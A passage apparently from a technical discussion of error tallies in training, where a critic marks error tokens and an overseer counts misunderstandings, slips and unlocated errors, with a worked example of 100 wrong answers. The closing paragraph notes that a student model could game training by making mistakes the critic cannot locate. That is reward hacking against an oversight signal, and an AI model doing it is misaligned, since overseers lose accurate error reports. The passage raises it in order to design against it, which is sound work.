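This also makes the totals reflect the uncertainty about where errors occurred. In the example with 100 wrong answers, the 30 misunderstandings with answer-only edits would move from "slip" to "not located". The overseer would then count 30 misunderstandings, 40 slips and 30 errors not located, and could conclude that misunderstandings make up between 30% and 60% of the errors, a range that includes the true share of 60%.

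In training, an answer with an unlocated error should get no token marks, but it should still count as a failure. If such answers were not penalized, the student would do better by making mistakes that the critic can't locate.
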